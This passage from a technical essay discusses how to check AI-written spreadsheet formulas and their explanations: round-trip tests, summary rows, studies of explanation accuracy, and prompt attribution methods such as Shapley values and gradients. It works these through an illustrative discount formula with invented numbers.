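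The round trip can also pass when both directions share an error. Suppose the model writes `>=` for "more than 500" with a probability of 0.58, the invented figure used earlier for "over 500". The wrong explanation then leads back to the original formula in 58% of trips. The probability that five independent trips all pass is 0.58⁵, or about 7%. Repetition helps here because the software samples its tokens. If it always took the most likely token, every trip would pass despite the wrong explanation.

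A failed round trip isn't conclusive either, since the second session may produce the wrong formula from a correct explanation. Khatib and colleagues decided against round trips for this reason. They were looking for changes as small as a single comparison sign, and thought errors in rewriting the code could make it unclear whether the explanation had captured the change.

In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether failures come from turning an expression into text or from turning the text back into an expression. They generated 2,450 nested arithmetic expressions and had 16 models write each one as a word problem without mathematical symbols. Every model then tried to recover the expressions from all 16 models' texts, including its own. The best pair, with GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, recovered 92.9% of the expressions.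 In at least 73.6% of all failed attempts, none of the 16 models recovered the original expression from the text, so the researchers attribute the failures to the text.

That result depends heavily on the weaker writers. When one of the four strongest models wrote the text, the reader caused 60% to 97% of the failures, partly because the readers included some very small models. Accuracy also fell as expressions became more complicated, from 88% for three operations to 71% for eight with the strongest writers. These percentages don't carry over to spreadsheet assistants, because the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes and a word problem is a harder way to convey a formula than an ordinary explanation.

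Their method suggests a way to interpret repeated attempts to rebuild the formula from the explanation, ideally with more than one model. If the new formulas agree with each other but differ from the original, the explanation is probably clear but wrong. If the new formulas all differ from each other, the explanation is probably ambiguous.

### Summary rows for large tables

A user with thousands of rows can't check an explanation against every row. ColDeco, the Excel add-in from the previous section, shortens the check by showing summary rows, which are examples of the different ways a calculation behaves on the user's data.

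The add-in first splits the calculation completely, even if the user hasn't opened the helper columns. It then tags the input, intermediate and output values in each row to record whether each is an error, an empty text, TRUE or positive. If a text column has no more than three distinct values, each value is also a tag. Rows with identical tags in every column form a group, and the add-in shows one row from each group with the number of others like it. In the initials example, this produces a group of nine rows and a group of two. The smaller group contains the people without a middle name, whose initials are missing.

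The same rules would give five groups for the discount table. The amount, the raw discount and the capped discount are positive in every row, so the table below leaves them out. A dash means the value has no tag.

| Rows | Customer type | Amount >= 500 | Type = "Returning" | Both conditions | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | Returning | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | positive |
| 5 | New | TRUE | – | – | – |
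| 6 | empty | TRUE | – | – | – |
| 7 | Returning | – | TRUE | – | – |
| 8 | New | – | – | – | – |

Row 3 is grouped with rows 2 and 4 because 500 passes the test, as 800 and 1,400 do. The user sees only one of the three rows, and if that is row 2 or row 4, nothing looks wrong. The tags also don't separate row 4, where the cap applies, from the other two. Summary rows are good for finding blanks, errors and conditions that are true in some rows and false in others, but Ferdowsi and colleagues didn't include a tag for a value that equals the limit it is compared with. Such a tag would put row 3 in its own group.

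### How often model-written explanations are accurate

*SODBench* (Indika and Molybog, 2025) sounds like the study closest to this question, but it measures how closely a model's description matches the wording of another description, not whether it is accurate. It tested five models on code that operates on spreadsheets, for example by making charts and pivot tables or by formatting cells. Indika and Molybog had a model-driven agent carry out 221 tasks from an existing collection and kept 111 pieces of code whose results matched the correct workbooks, each with a description that a model had written along the way. The five models then described 107 of these pieces of code, and their descriptions were compared with the original ones. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o scored highest, with no significant difference between them. On ROUGE-L, a measure of matching wording that runs from 0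 to 1, they scored about 0.52, while Gemma 2 9B scored 0.155.

The paper concludes that models can write accurate spreadsheet documentation, but word overlap can't establish that. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the reference is "Give returning customers 10% off orders of at least 500", the wrong description "Give returning customers 10% off orders of more than 500" scores 0.8, since eight of its ten words match. The correct description "Orders from 500 upwards earn returning customers a 10% discount" scores 0.3. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o wrote the original descriptions, and this may also have favoured those two models.

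Kang and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. BLEU, another word-overlap measure that SODBench uses, was one of the nine methods that had no significant relationship with accuracy. They also checked 540 model-written comments by hand against the code and human-written comments. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement about what the code did or what it was for, as did a third of GPT-3's and at least half of those from StarCoder, an open model.

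Singh, Kanade and colleagues (2024) report the best available figures for real spreadsheet formulas in *An empirical study of validating synthetic data for formula generation*. They had GPT-4 describe 7,833 formulas from public Excel workbooks, then used GPT-4 to test the descriptions in three ways.

| Test of the description | Descriptions that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 judged whether it matched the formula | 5,246 (67%) |
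| GPT-4 wrote Python from it, and the Python gave the formula's results | 4,095 (52%) |
| GPT-4 predicted the formula's results from it directly | 2,266 (29%) |
| None of the three | 1,403 (18%) |

The wide spread shows how much the result depends on the test. The second test, a round trip through Python, can fail because a spreadsheet function has no easy equivalent there. The third requires a model to do arithmetic without running code. None of the percentages is therefore an accuracy rate. The tests do seem useful, because models that Singh and colleagues trained on descriptions that passed usually wrote better formulas than models trained on rejected ones. But the descriptions that passed also tended to belong to simpler formulas, so the accuracy of the descriptions may not be the only reason.

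The most recent evidence is more encouraging. Khatib and colleagues made 150 changes to 50 short Python programs written by people. One of the researchers then compared the models' explanations from before and after each change to judge whether the change was visible. It was visible in 49.3% of cases with GPT-4 and 85.3% with GPT-5.2. For changed operators, which would include swapping `>=` for `>`, the share rose from 44% to 88%. The remaining cases aren't all false explanations, because a change could also go unnoticed when both explanations were true but too general to mention it.

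These were single-function programs. In an earlier part of the study, GPT-4 did far worse on complicated programs, finding only 17.3% of the changes in those that run several tasks at once. GPT-5.2 also called the altered code wrong in nearly half the cases where it detected the change. Khatib and colleagues suspect it may have recognised departures from well-known algorithms instead of working out what the code did. A model couldn't detect the mistake in the discount formula that way, because `>=500` is an ordinary condition that is wrong only given the user's request.

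## Finding which parts of the prompt shaped the formula

The checks in the previous section can't show why the model wrote `>=`. An attribution method is a way to look for the reason in the prompt. It scores each part of the prompt for its influence on the output. Colouring the highest-scoring parts produces a prompt highlight, the kind of display Thorne suggested for spreadsheets.

Attribution methods fall into three main families. Some add up attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The rest make deliberate changes to the prompt, called perturbations, and check whether the output changes.

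Attention and gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. Developers usually reach a commercial model through an API, which takes a prompt and returns text, so they can use only perturbation methods. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, tried twelve methods on models that write Python. They could use only the two perturbation methods on GPT-4, because OpenAI doesn't give users the model's attention weights or gradients.

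### Deleting one phrase at a time

The simplest perturbation is to delete a phrase, ask for the formula again and compare the result with the original. Three phrases in the discount request set conditions or limits: "over 500" (T, the threshold), "from a returning customer" (R, the customer type) and "cap the discount at 100" (K, the cap). The rest of the request, which asks for a 10% discount on each order, stays in every version.

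The table below lists all eight combinations of these phrases. The formulas are assumptions about what a model might write, not real output. Each combination's score is the number of rows where its formula gives the same result as the original formula. The original gives 50 in row 3, so a new formula that also gives 50 there counts as a match, even though the user wanted 0.

| Phrases kept | Assumed formula | Rows that match | Score |
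|---|---|---|---|
| None | `=B2*0.1` | 2, 3 | 2 |
| T | `=IF(B2>=500,B2*0.1,0)` | 2, 3, 7, 8 | 4 |
| R | `=IF(C2="Returning",B2*0.1,0)` | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 | 5 |
| K | `=MIN(B2*0.1,100)` | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| T, R | `=IF(AND(B2>=500,C2="Returning"),B2*0.1,0)` | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |
| T, K | `=IF(B2>=500,MIN(B2*0.1,100),0)` | 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 5 |
| R, K | `=IF(C2="Returning",MIN(B2*0.1,100),0)` | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 6 |
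| T, R, K | The original formula | All | 7 |

If v(S) is the score of a prompt with the phrases S, and X is the full set of phrases, the influence of a phrase x is:

influence(x) = v(X) − v(X without x)

Deleting the threshold reduces the score from 7 to 6, so T has an influence of 1. By the same calculation, R has an influence of 2 and K an influence of 1.

These add up to 4, but the full prompt scores 5 points higher than the prompt with none of the phrases. The missing point comes from row 8, an order of 300 from a new customer. Deleting only the threshold or only the customer type leaves the discount at 0, because the remaining phrase is enough to rule it out. Neither phrase therefore gets any credit for this row, although deleting both would give the customer a discount of 30.

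Deleting one part of the prompt at a time misses a part's influence when another part gives the same information. If the column heading also said "Discount on orders over 500", for example, deleting the threshold from the request might change nothing. The method can also give too much credit. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes a case in which a result worth 1 point appears only when two features are both present. Deleting either feature loses the whole point, so each is credited with 1 point and the credits add up to 2.

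### Sharing credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves both problems by averaging over every order in which the phrases could join the prompt. A phrase gets credit for the amount it changes the score when it joins. Its formula is:

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! × (|X| − |S| − 1)! / |X|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of phrases in S, and |X| is the number in the full set. The first bracket is the share of the possible orders in which exactly the phrases in S come before phrase i. Three phrases have six possible orders. A phrase comes first in a third of them and last in another third. In the remaining third it comes second, with each of the other two phrases before it equally often. For the discount request, this gives:

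φ(T) = ⅓ × (4 − 2) + ⅙ × (6 − 5) + ⅙ × (5 − 3) + ⅓ × (7 − 6) = 1.5

φ(R) = ⅓ × (5 − 2) + ⅙ × (6 − 4) + ⅙ × (6 − 3) + ⅓ × (7 − 5) = 2.5

φ(K) = ⅓ × (3 − 2) + ⅙ × (5 − 4) + ⅙ × (6 − 5) + ⅓ × (7 − 6) = 1

Now the scores add up to 5. Whichever of the threshold and the customer type joins earlier gets the credit for row 8. Each joins before the other in half of the orders, so each receives half a point. The threshold also gets one point from row 7, the customer type gets two from rows 5 and 6, and the cap gets one from row 4.

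Shapley values have three properties that make them popular for attribution. The scores add up to the total change, phrases that contribute equally get equal scores, and a phrase that never changes anything gets 0. Scores from deleting one phrase at a time have the last two properties but not the first.

The scores depend on the table as well as the prompt. Another order of 1,400 from a returning customer would raise the cap's score from 1 to 2, even though the request and the formula would stay the same.

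They also don't explain the mistake in row 3. All eight formulas return 50 there, because a tenth of 500 is 50 with or without a threshold. The user can learn from the calculation which phrases account for the results in column D, but not why the model wrote `>=` instead of `>`. To investigate that, the user needs a score that measures something about the sign itself, such as the probability the model gave it.

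Exact Shapley values also require twice as many prompts for each added phrase, so three phrases require eight prompts, ten require 1,024 and twenty require more than a million. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, can estimate them from a sample of the possible prompts, and Kou and colleagues used 50 altered prompts. LIME, an older method, also uses many altered prompts, but it fits a simple model to the results and takes that model's weights as the scores.

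Naudot and colleagues propose a compromise, a sliding window that calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring phrases at a time and keeps all the others in the prompt. With a window of two, the discount request has one window for T and R and another for R and K. The customer type scores 2.5 in the first window but only 2 in the second, where the threshold is always present and already accounts for row 8. Its average is 2.25, so the three scores add up to 4.75 instead of 5. But with twenty phrases, the window would need at most 76 prompts.

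### Attention and gradients

Researchers can study the comparison sign more directly if they can run the model themselves. As the model writes each token, its attention heads assign weights to the tokens before it. In each head, these weights add up to 1. A model has several heads in each of many layers. CodeGen-2.7B, one of the models in the study by Kou and colleagues, has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so every earlier token gets 1,024 weights at each step. A simple way to combine them is to add them up:

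score(i) = Σ over steps t, layers l and heads h of a(t, l, h, i)

Here, a(t, l, h, i) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to prompt token i at step t. An explanation of only the `>=` would sum over just the step that produced it.

Researchers disagree about which weights to include. Some use only the first layer, which they believe reflects individual words, while others include deeper layers to capture connections between distant words. Six of the twelve methods Kou and colleagues tried use weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, taken either when the model read the prompt or when it wrote the code.

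A high attention weight on a word doesn't show how the word affected the output. The model might give "over" a high weight at this step because the word makes `>` more likely, which would have worked against the `>=` it wrote. In deeper layers, each token's position also holds information from other tokens, so a weight on "500" may partly reflect "over".

Gradient methods start from a number the researcher wants to explain, such as the probability of `>=`. The model represents each input token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Software can work backwards through the model's calculations to find out how much the probability would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. If F(X) is the probability given the input X, and xᵢ is the embedding of token i, the two methods in the study are:

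saliency: sᵢ = ∂F(X)/∂xᵢ

input times gradient: sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F(X)/∂xᵢ

The gradient is a list of numbers too, so saliency must reduce it to a single score, usually its length. Suppose the embedding of "over" is (2, −1) and its gradient is (0.05, 0.02). (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.) The saliency score is √(0.05² + 0.02²), or about 0.054. Input times gradient gives 2 × 0.05 + (−1) × 0.02 = 0.08. This suggests that replacing the embedding with zeros would reduce the probability of `>=` by about 0.08, for example from 0.58 to 0.50. This figure is only an estimate, because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and replacing the embedding with zeros is a large one.

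Gradients can be misleading when the model is very confident. If the probability of `>=` is 0.999, a slight change to "over" will hardly affect it, even if deleting the word would change it a lot. A method called integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

### The smallest set of tokens that gives the same result

Another approach is to start with an empty context and add tokens until the model makes the same prediction. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, call the resulting set of tokens a rationale. The best rationale for a token y is the smallest set S that makes y the model's most likely next token:

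minimise |S| such that the most likely token given S is y

Checking every possible set would take too long, so they use a greedy algorithm. It tries each available token, keeps the one that raises the probability of y the most, and repeats until y is the most likely next token. In one of their examples, the target is "bark" and the rationale already contains "dogs". Adding "hungry" gives "bark" a probability of 0.13 and adding "loud" gives it 0.41, so the algorithm keeps "loud".

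The available tokens include the part of the formula that the model has already written. For the `>=` in the discount formula, the algorithm might proceed like this, again with invented numbers:

| Token added | Probability of `>=` | Most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| `B2`, from the formula so far | 0.12 | `)` |
| "500", from the request | 0.31 | `>` |
| "over", from the request | 0.46 | `>=` |

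The rationale is `B2`, "500" and "over". If "500" had been enough to make `>=` the most likely token, the algorithm would have stopped before it reached "over". That would show that the model can produce `>=` without "over", but "over" could still have affected the probability of `>=` when the model read the full prompt. A rationale shows which words are enough to produce a token, so it differs from deletion, which tests whether the model needs a word.

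The algorithm works only if the token is the model's most probable token given the full prompt. If the software had sampled `>` with a probability of 0.40 while `>=` had 0.58, `>=` would still be the most probable token after the algorithm had added every token in the prompt.

The method doesn't use attention weights or gradients, but it needs the model's probabilities for incomplete texts. Language models handle these poorly because they are trained on complete ones. When Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2 only the word "the", placed somewhere other than the start of the text, it predicted another "the". They addressed this by training the model a little further on texts with words missing, which did not make it worse at predicting complete texts.

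*On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algorithm in CodeQ, its method for code models. The paper tests CodeQ on Python with codeparrot-small, a model with only 110 million parameters, after 60,000 steps of extra training on incomplete texts. Someone who can only use a commercial model through an API can't do this extra training. The results also describe the retrained model, which may not behave exactly like the original.

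After finding a rationale for each generated token, CodeQ sorts the tokens into categories, such as conditionals, operators, punctuation and nouns. It can combine the results from many programs to show which categories a model tends to rely on. The categories also help explain single predictions. In one example, the rationale for the Python keyword `else` included the word "if" twice, but both came from English text, not from a condition in the code. A spreadsheet version could similarly distinguish the "500" in the request from the 500 in the sample data.

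### Words, phrases or larger features

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores for individual tokens are hard to use, because the influence of one requirement is spread over many tokens and programmers don't think about a prompt one token at a time. The paper's method, FeatureSHAP, first groups the tokens into larger features, such as the main task or a constraint, and then calculates a Shapley value for each feature. Grouping 200 tokens into eight features reduces the number of possible combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

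For Python tasks, another language model divides the prompt into features. It has to copy the text exactly, and the software checks that the pieces add up to the original prompt. In ten attempts per prompt, the model produced its most common division 86% of the time on average, but 20% for the least consistent prompt. Its divisions were closer to a human annotator's than those made by splitting the prompt at full stops.

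The right size for a feature depends on the question. If the threshold and customer type formed one feature, the user couldn't tell from a high score which of them mattered. Even "over 500" is too large for investigating the comparison sign, which might depend on "over" alone. *MExGen*, the method in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), starts with larger units, such as sentences, and then divides them into phrases or words where more detail would help. For a long prompt, this avoids making hundreds of calls to test words in sentences that had no influence.

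### Deleting or replacing, and the rest of the prompt

Deletion can leave a prompt that no user would write. Without "500", the request begins "For each order over from a returning customer", and the model may react to the broken sentence instead of the missing number. Vitale and colleagues accept this risk because Shapley values are based on features being present or absent.

Replacing a token keeps the sentence intact. Kou and colleagues tested a method that hides one token at a time and fills the gap with a prediction from BERT, an older language model. The code-writing model then writes new code from the resulting prompt, and a word-overlap measure compares it with the original code. If BERT predicts the token that was already there, the prompt doesn't change, so the test can't show whether that token mattered.

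For studying the comparison sign, replacing words works better than deleting them. Deleting "over 500" would probably remove the comparison from the formula, leaving no sign to study. Replacing "over" with "more than" keeps the comparison and tests whether a clearer phrase would have led to `>`. The result applies only to those two phrases, and another replacement might have a different effect.

Kou et al. and Vitale et al. scored parts of written programming tasks. A prompt for a spreadsheet formula often contains other things that could have influenced the model, and the same methods can test whether they did.

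| Part of the prompt | Possible change | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| The word "over" | Replace it with "more than" | Whether the wording led to `>=` |
| The heading "Amount" | Change it to "Order total" | Whether the heading affected the formula |
| The order of exactly 500 | Change it to 510 | Whether the sample data led to `>=` |
| A shipping formula in the next column, `=IF(B2>=1000,"Free","Paid")` | Change `>=` to `>` | Whether the model copied the sign from a neighbouring formula |

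The shipping formula is a new assumption for this example, but real sheets often contain similar formulas. A model that continues patterns in its prompt might well copy a sign from one of them. Highlighting only the user's request would not reveal this.

Each test should start in a new conversation, because the model might otherwise copy its earlier formula. If a test changes the sample data in the prompt, the new formula should still run on the original rows, because a different result could otherwise come from the data. A spreadsheet assistant may add instructions that users can't see or change, so users' tests can't measure the influence of those instructions.

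### Comparing the formulas

The choice of comparison can change the scores. Suppose we test only whether each version of the discount formula gives the discounts the user wanted in all seven rows. The original formula fails because of row 3, and so do the other seven versions in the example, so every phrase would get a score of 0. Vitale and colleagues rejected pass-or-fail tests for this reason.

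Comparing the exact text has the opposite problem. Only the full prompt reproduces the original formula exactly, so each phrase would get a Shapley value of one third, hiding the difference between the customer type and the cap. The comparison would also treat `B2*0.1` and `B2*10%` as different, although they always give the same result.

FeatureSHAP uses CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two pieces of code are in wording, structure and how data moves through them. This allows for partial matches, but changing `>=` to `>` affects the score only slightly, even though it is the difference that matters to the user. Comparing the formulas' results reveals the change only when an order is exactly 500. The simplest way to answer a question about one part of the formula is to record that part directly, for instance by counting how often the model writes `>=`.

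### Separating influence from chance

Sampling alone can change the comparison sign, so getting a different formula after changing the prompt doesn't prove that the change had an effect. With the invented probabilities used earlier, sampling would change the sign in 42% of attempts. The user therefore needs several formulas from each version of the prompt.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses a small version of this test. The researchers removed each of three parts of a prompt in turn, collected five answers for each version, and measured how often the answer changed. On a maths problem about a jigsaw puzzle, the model answered 1 all five times when given the full prompt. Without the puzzle's size and the speeds of the two people solving it, the model answered 1 four times and 2 once, a difference that could easily be chance.

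Detecting small effects takes many more formulas. Suppose that changing the order of 500 to 510 reduces the probability of `>=` from 0.58 to 0.48. With 20 formulas from each prompt, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so we could easily miss the effect. About 200 formulas from each prompt would reduce the standard error to 5 points, half the size of the effect.

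Sampling can also make Shapley values add up to the wrong total. In the discount example, the values of all three phrases depend on the score for the prompt with T and R. Suppose the model writes `>=` the first time the software runs that prompt, for a score of 6, but writes `>` when the software runs it again to calculate the cap's value, for a score of 5. The cap's Shapley value then rises from 1 to about 1.33, and the three values add up to about 5.33 instead of 5.

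Naudot and colleagues suggest saving each result and using it throughout the calculation, which makes the values add up correctly. If the saved score is 5, the values become about 1.33 for T, 2.33 for R and 1.33 for K. These add up to 5 but still contain the error from one unlucky sample. Averaging several formulas for each prompt reduces that error.

Another solution is to have the software always choose the most likely token, as Vitale and colleagues did. This removes most of the randomness, but it hides effects that don't change the model's first choice. If the probability of `>=` dropped from 0.58 to 0.52, the formula would still contain `>=` every time, whereas a slightly larger drop could change every formula to `>`.

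A user with access to the model's probabilities does not need to generate new formulas. The method in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the original output and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each of its tokens if the prompt had been changed. For the discount formula, this could detect the drop from 0.58 to 0.52 directly. When the researchers used sampling, they ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most common response. A user who wants to explain a particular mistake would have to choose the formula that contains it instead, even if the model rarely wrote that formula.

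### Keeping the cost down

Vitale and colleagues compared FeatureSHAP with TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores individual tokens. For Python code written by GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, FeatureSHAP tried about seven combinations per task and TokenSHAP about 142. On average, FeatureSHAP cost about $0.002 and took about 15 seconds, compared with about $0.015 and 51 seconds for TokenSHAP.

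Even with only three features, seven combinations are too few to compute exact Shapley values, so the version that uses seven gives a rough estimate. Vitale and colleagues used the lowest sampling setting, which includes only what they call the essential combinations. With so few, the method may miss the kind of overlap seen in row 8.

Repeated attempts multiply the number of formulas needed. Testing six parts of a spreadsheet prompt with 200 formulas per version would take 1,400 formulas for one-at-a-time changes and 12,800 for exact Shapley values. It makes sense to start by changing one part at a time, with a few attempts for each change, and then repeat only the tests that suggest an effect. If two parts might duplicate each other, such as a threshold that appears in both the request and a heading, the user can also change both together, which takes one extra version of the prompt rather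 than all 64.

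## What prompt highlights show and what they miss

Suppose an attribution method marks "over 500" as the most influential phrase in the discount request. The prompt highlight is correct, since changing the phrase to "over 800" would change the formula's threshold. But the model still translated the phrase incorrectly, because the formula gives a discount of 50 on an order of exactly 500.

Another model might read the request correctly and write `>`. The threshold in its formula would depend on the same phrase, so its highlight could look identical. The colours show which words influenced a formula but not how the model interpreted them, and the mistake in row 3 is a misinterpretation.

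Highlights can be more useful for spotting words that had no influence. If "cap the discount at 100" has no colour, the model may not have used it, so the user knows to check whether the formula includes a cap. But colours can also distract the user from the rest of the request. In a survey by Vitale and colleagues, one participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but missed the others.

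### Do models rely on the words programmers would choose?

Kou and colleagues used attribution methods to find which words influenced six code-writing models, then compared them with the words people considered important. Two experienced programmers marked the important words in 1,138 Python tasks, about 7 out of 30 words per task, and a third independently marked 164 of the tasks as a check. The study dates from 2024 and most of its models were weak even then, so it provides little evidence about current assistants.

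Kou and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. BERT masking, which replaces one token at a time, agreed with the programmers better than any other perturbation method. Its alpha was still below 0.3 for every model, and they concluded that the models don't reason about programming tasks the way people do.

The numbers don't support such a broad conclusion. This table shows the agreement for each model's ten highest-scoring tokens and the share of tasks the model solved.

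| Model | Tasks solved | Alpha with BERT masking | Alpha with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 23.7% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| InCoder-1.3B | 15.2% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| GPT-J-6B | 11.6% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| PolyCoder-2.7B | 5.6% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| CodeParrot-1.5B | 3.6% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 agrees least with the programmers according to BERT masking and most according to SHAP. Both results are for the same model and tasks, so the difference must come from the attribution method. Agreement also has little to do with ability. The highest alpha in the study, 0.48, came from an attention method applied to CodeParrot, which solved the fewest tasks.

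Kou and colleagues also examined 211 wrong solutions and found that five patterns in the highlights could explain 57 of them, or 27%. In 32 cases, the model gave little weight to words describing a condition, a property, an operation or a type of data. In one task, for example, the text had to have an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but CodeGen's code required at least one "b". The words "zero or more" were not among those that most influenced the model.

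In the other 25 cases, the model gave a high weight to the right word and still wrote the wrong code. When asked for the nth Bell number, a quantity from combinatorics, CodeGen gave "bell" a high weight but wrote code that calculates a factorial. This was the most common of the five patterns, and it also occurred with "over 500".

The 27% is probably an upper limit on what the highlights explain. The researchers looked for these patterns only in wrong solutions, but important words often lack a highlight. Across all the tasks, CodeGen's ten highest-scoring tokens covered only about 69% of the words the programmers had marked. To show that missing highlights are associated with errors, someone would have to count how often they also occur in correct solutions. The patterns explained an even smaller share of GPT-4's errors, 3 out of 39.

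Finally, 22 students rated three kinds of highlight on eight tasks, with code written by CodeGen. They preferred SHAP and said it matched their own attention best. But across the full set of tasks, SHAP's highlights for CodeGen matched the programmers' marks less well than those of input times gradient, which the students had also seen (0.17 against 0.31). Different people and tasks could account for this, but there is still no single measure of whether highlights agree with people. After seeing the highlights, 14 of the 22 still said they lacked trust in the model. Some wanted to know which words had led to which part of the code, as with the link between "over" and `>=`.

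### Brackets, indentation and loops

CodeQ, the method from the previous section that looks for a small set of tokens sufficient for a prediction, produced even lower agreement. In the latest version of the work, *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2026), Khati, Velasco and colleagues report that codeparrot-small relies much more on surface features such as indentation and punctuation than on the logic of the code. For prompts containing the start of a function, punctuation appeared in the rationales about 36,600 times per trial, conditionals about 330 times and loops about 260 times.

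These are raw counts, though, and code contains far more punctuation than loops. The discount formula has ten brackets and commas but only one IF, so a raw count would favor punctuation. The share of the prompts' punctuation that ended up in a rationale would be more informative. Loops rank above punctuation in another column of the same results, where the median probability recorded for tokens in rationales was 0.092 for loops and 0.058 for punctuation.

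Khati and colleagues defend their categories by showing that grouping tokens into them cuts the entropy (unpredictability) of the rationales by about half. They take this as evidence that the categories capture real patterns in the model's reasoning. But merging items into groups can never increase entropy, and random groups would usually reduce it too. The drop would be evidence only if it were larger than the drop from random groups.

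In their user study, 37 people looked at five Python completions and five Java tests and marked the tokens they thought were responsible for selected outputs. The researchers compared these marks with CodeQ's rationales using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens the two sets share by the number in either. The index was 0.074 for the Python completions and 0.306 for the Java tests. Two sets of seven tokens with one in common would score roughly 0.074.

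When the participants then rated the rationales, about 54% agreed with those for Python and 62% with those for Java, although their own choices had overlapped so little with the rationales. People may find an explanation reasonable once they see it, even if they would not have come up with it themselves, so the order of the questions can change how well a method appears to match human judgement.

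### Why agreement isn't a test of faithfulness

Suppose the model copied `>=` from the shipping formula in the next column. A faithful highlight would mark that formula, but most people would mark "over 500" instead, so the faithful highlight would score badly for agreement with people. A simple program that coloured every number and comparison word would probably score well without using the model.

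Some studies still use people's opinions to measure faithfulness. Vitale and colleagues asked a different group of 37 people whether the most strongly highlighted parts of a prompt mattered most to the model's output. The researchers took the median answer, 4 out of 5, as a sign of faithfulness. But the participants could only compare the highlights with their own expectations.

A better test changes the prompt and observes the model. If the highlighted words really influenced the output, removing them should make that output much less likely. If those words were enough to produce it, keeping only them should leave its probability nearly as high as before. Researchers call the two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

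comprehensiveness = P(output | full prompt) − P(output | prompt without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = P(output | full prompt) − P(output | highlighted words only)

A good highlight has a high comprehensiveness value and, confusingly, a low sufficiency value, because sufficiency measures what is lost when only the highlighted words are kept. To test a highlight of "over 500" in the discount example, we could keep the beginning of the formula, `=IF(AND(B2`, fixed in every run and record the probability that the next token is `>=`. The numbers below are invented.

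| Words in the request | Probability of `>=` |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.58 |
| All except "over 500" | 0.35 |
| All except two random words | 0.55 |
| Only "over 500" | 0.50 |
| Only two random words | 0.20 |

The comprehensiveness is 0.58 − 0.35 = 0.23, and the sufficiency value is 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08. Removing the random pair "for each" causes a drop of only 0.03, and keeping only that pair causes a drop of 0.38, so "over 500" does much better on both measures. Without this comparison, the drop of 0.23 might just be the effect of damaging the prompt in any way. The test should average many random pairs, preferably including some with numbers or other informative words, because "for each" is a weak baseline.

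In this example, the highlight passes both tests, but the formula is still wrong. The tests can show that the phrase influenced the comparison sign, which is all a highlight means.

### What the tests have found

Recent papers on attribution methods mostly run these tests on ordinary text instead of code. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, sets the embeddings of the selected tokens to zero and measures the change in the probability of the correct next token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses both measures, along with two others, on six models but only seven prompts. These papers can show which method does better on a factual question, but not how well it would find what made a model write a particular comparison sign.

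Badly damaged prompts also cause practical problems. A chat model that receives only "over 500" will probably ask what the user wants instead of writing a formula. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a similar problem with Llama, which might not answer in the required format, so the researchers added the marker that opens the assistant's turn to the end of the text. Keeping the beginning of the formula in place, as in the table above, serves the same purpose.

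The closest recent result for code is a check by Vitale and colleagues that works in the opposite direction. They added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar, to programming tasks and kept only the cases where the model wrote exactly the same code as before. A good method should score that sentence near 0. FeatureSHAP's average scores for code generation ranged from 0.010 to 0.029 across four models, while random scores averaged 0.161 to 0.180.

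The way the researchers selected the cases for this check means that deleting the irrelevant sentence from the full prompt never changes the code, which gives any method based on deletion an advantage over random scores. The check also tests only whether the method ignores an irrelevant sentence, so FeatureSHAP could pass and still rank the relevant parts in the wrong order. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that low scores for irrelevant text are necessary but not sufficient, and they leave tests of the high-scoring parts for future work.

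In their harder version, the irrelevant sentence comes from another programming task. They also asked GPT-5-mini to guess the scores from the prompt, the code and a list of the prompt's parts, without running the models being scored. Its averages for the irrelevant sentence were 0.014 to 0.028, close to FeatureSHAP's 0.009 to 0.025, though FeatureSHAP was significantly better for three of the four models. A good guess about which parts of the prompt should matter can nearly pass this check, so passing it is weak evidence that a method has measured which parts affected the code.

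A user of a commercial assistant might instead compute highlights on an open model, which gives access to its probabilities and gradients. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested how well such highlights carry over between models, using general text. The median agreement between two models on the effects of deleting text was 0.451 for whole sentences but only 0.168 for single words. An open model might therefore help identify an influential paragraph in a long prompt, but it would be a poor guide to whether "over" affected the comparison sign in another model's formula.

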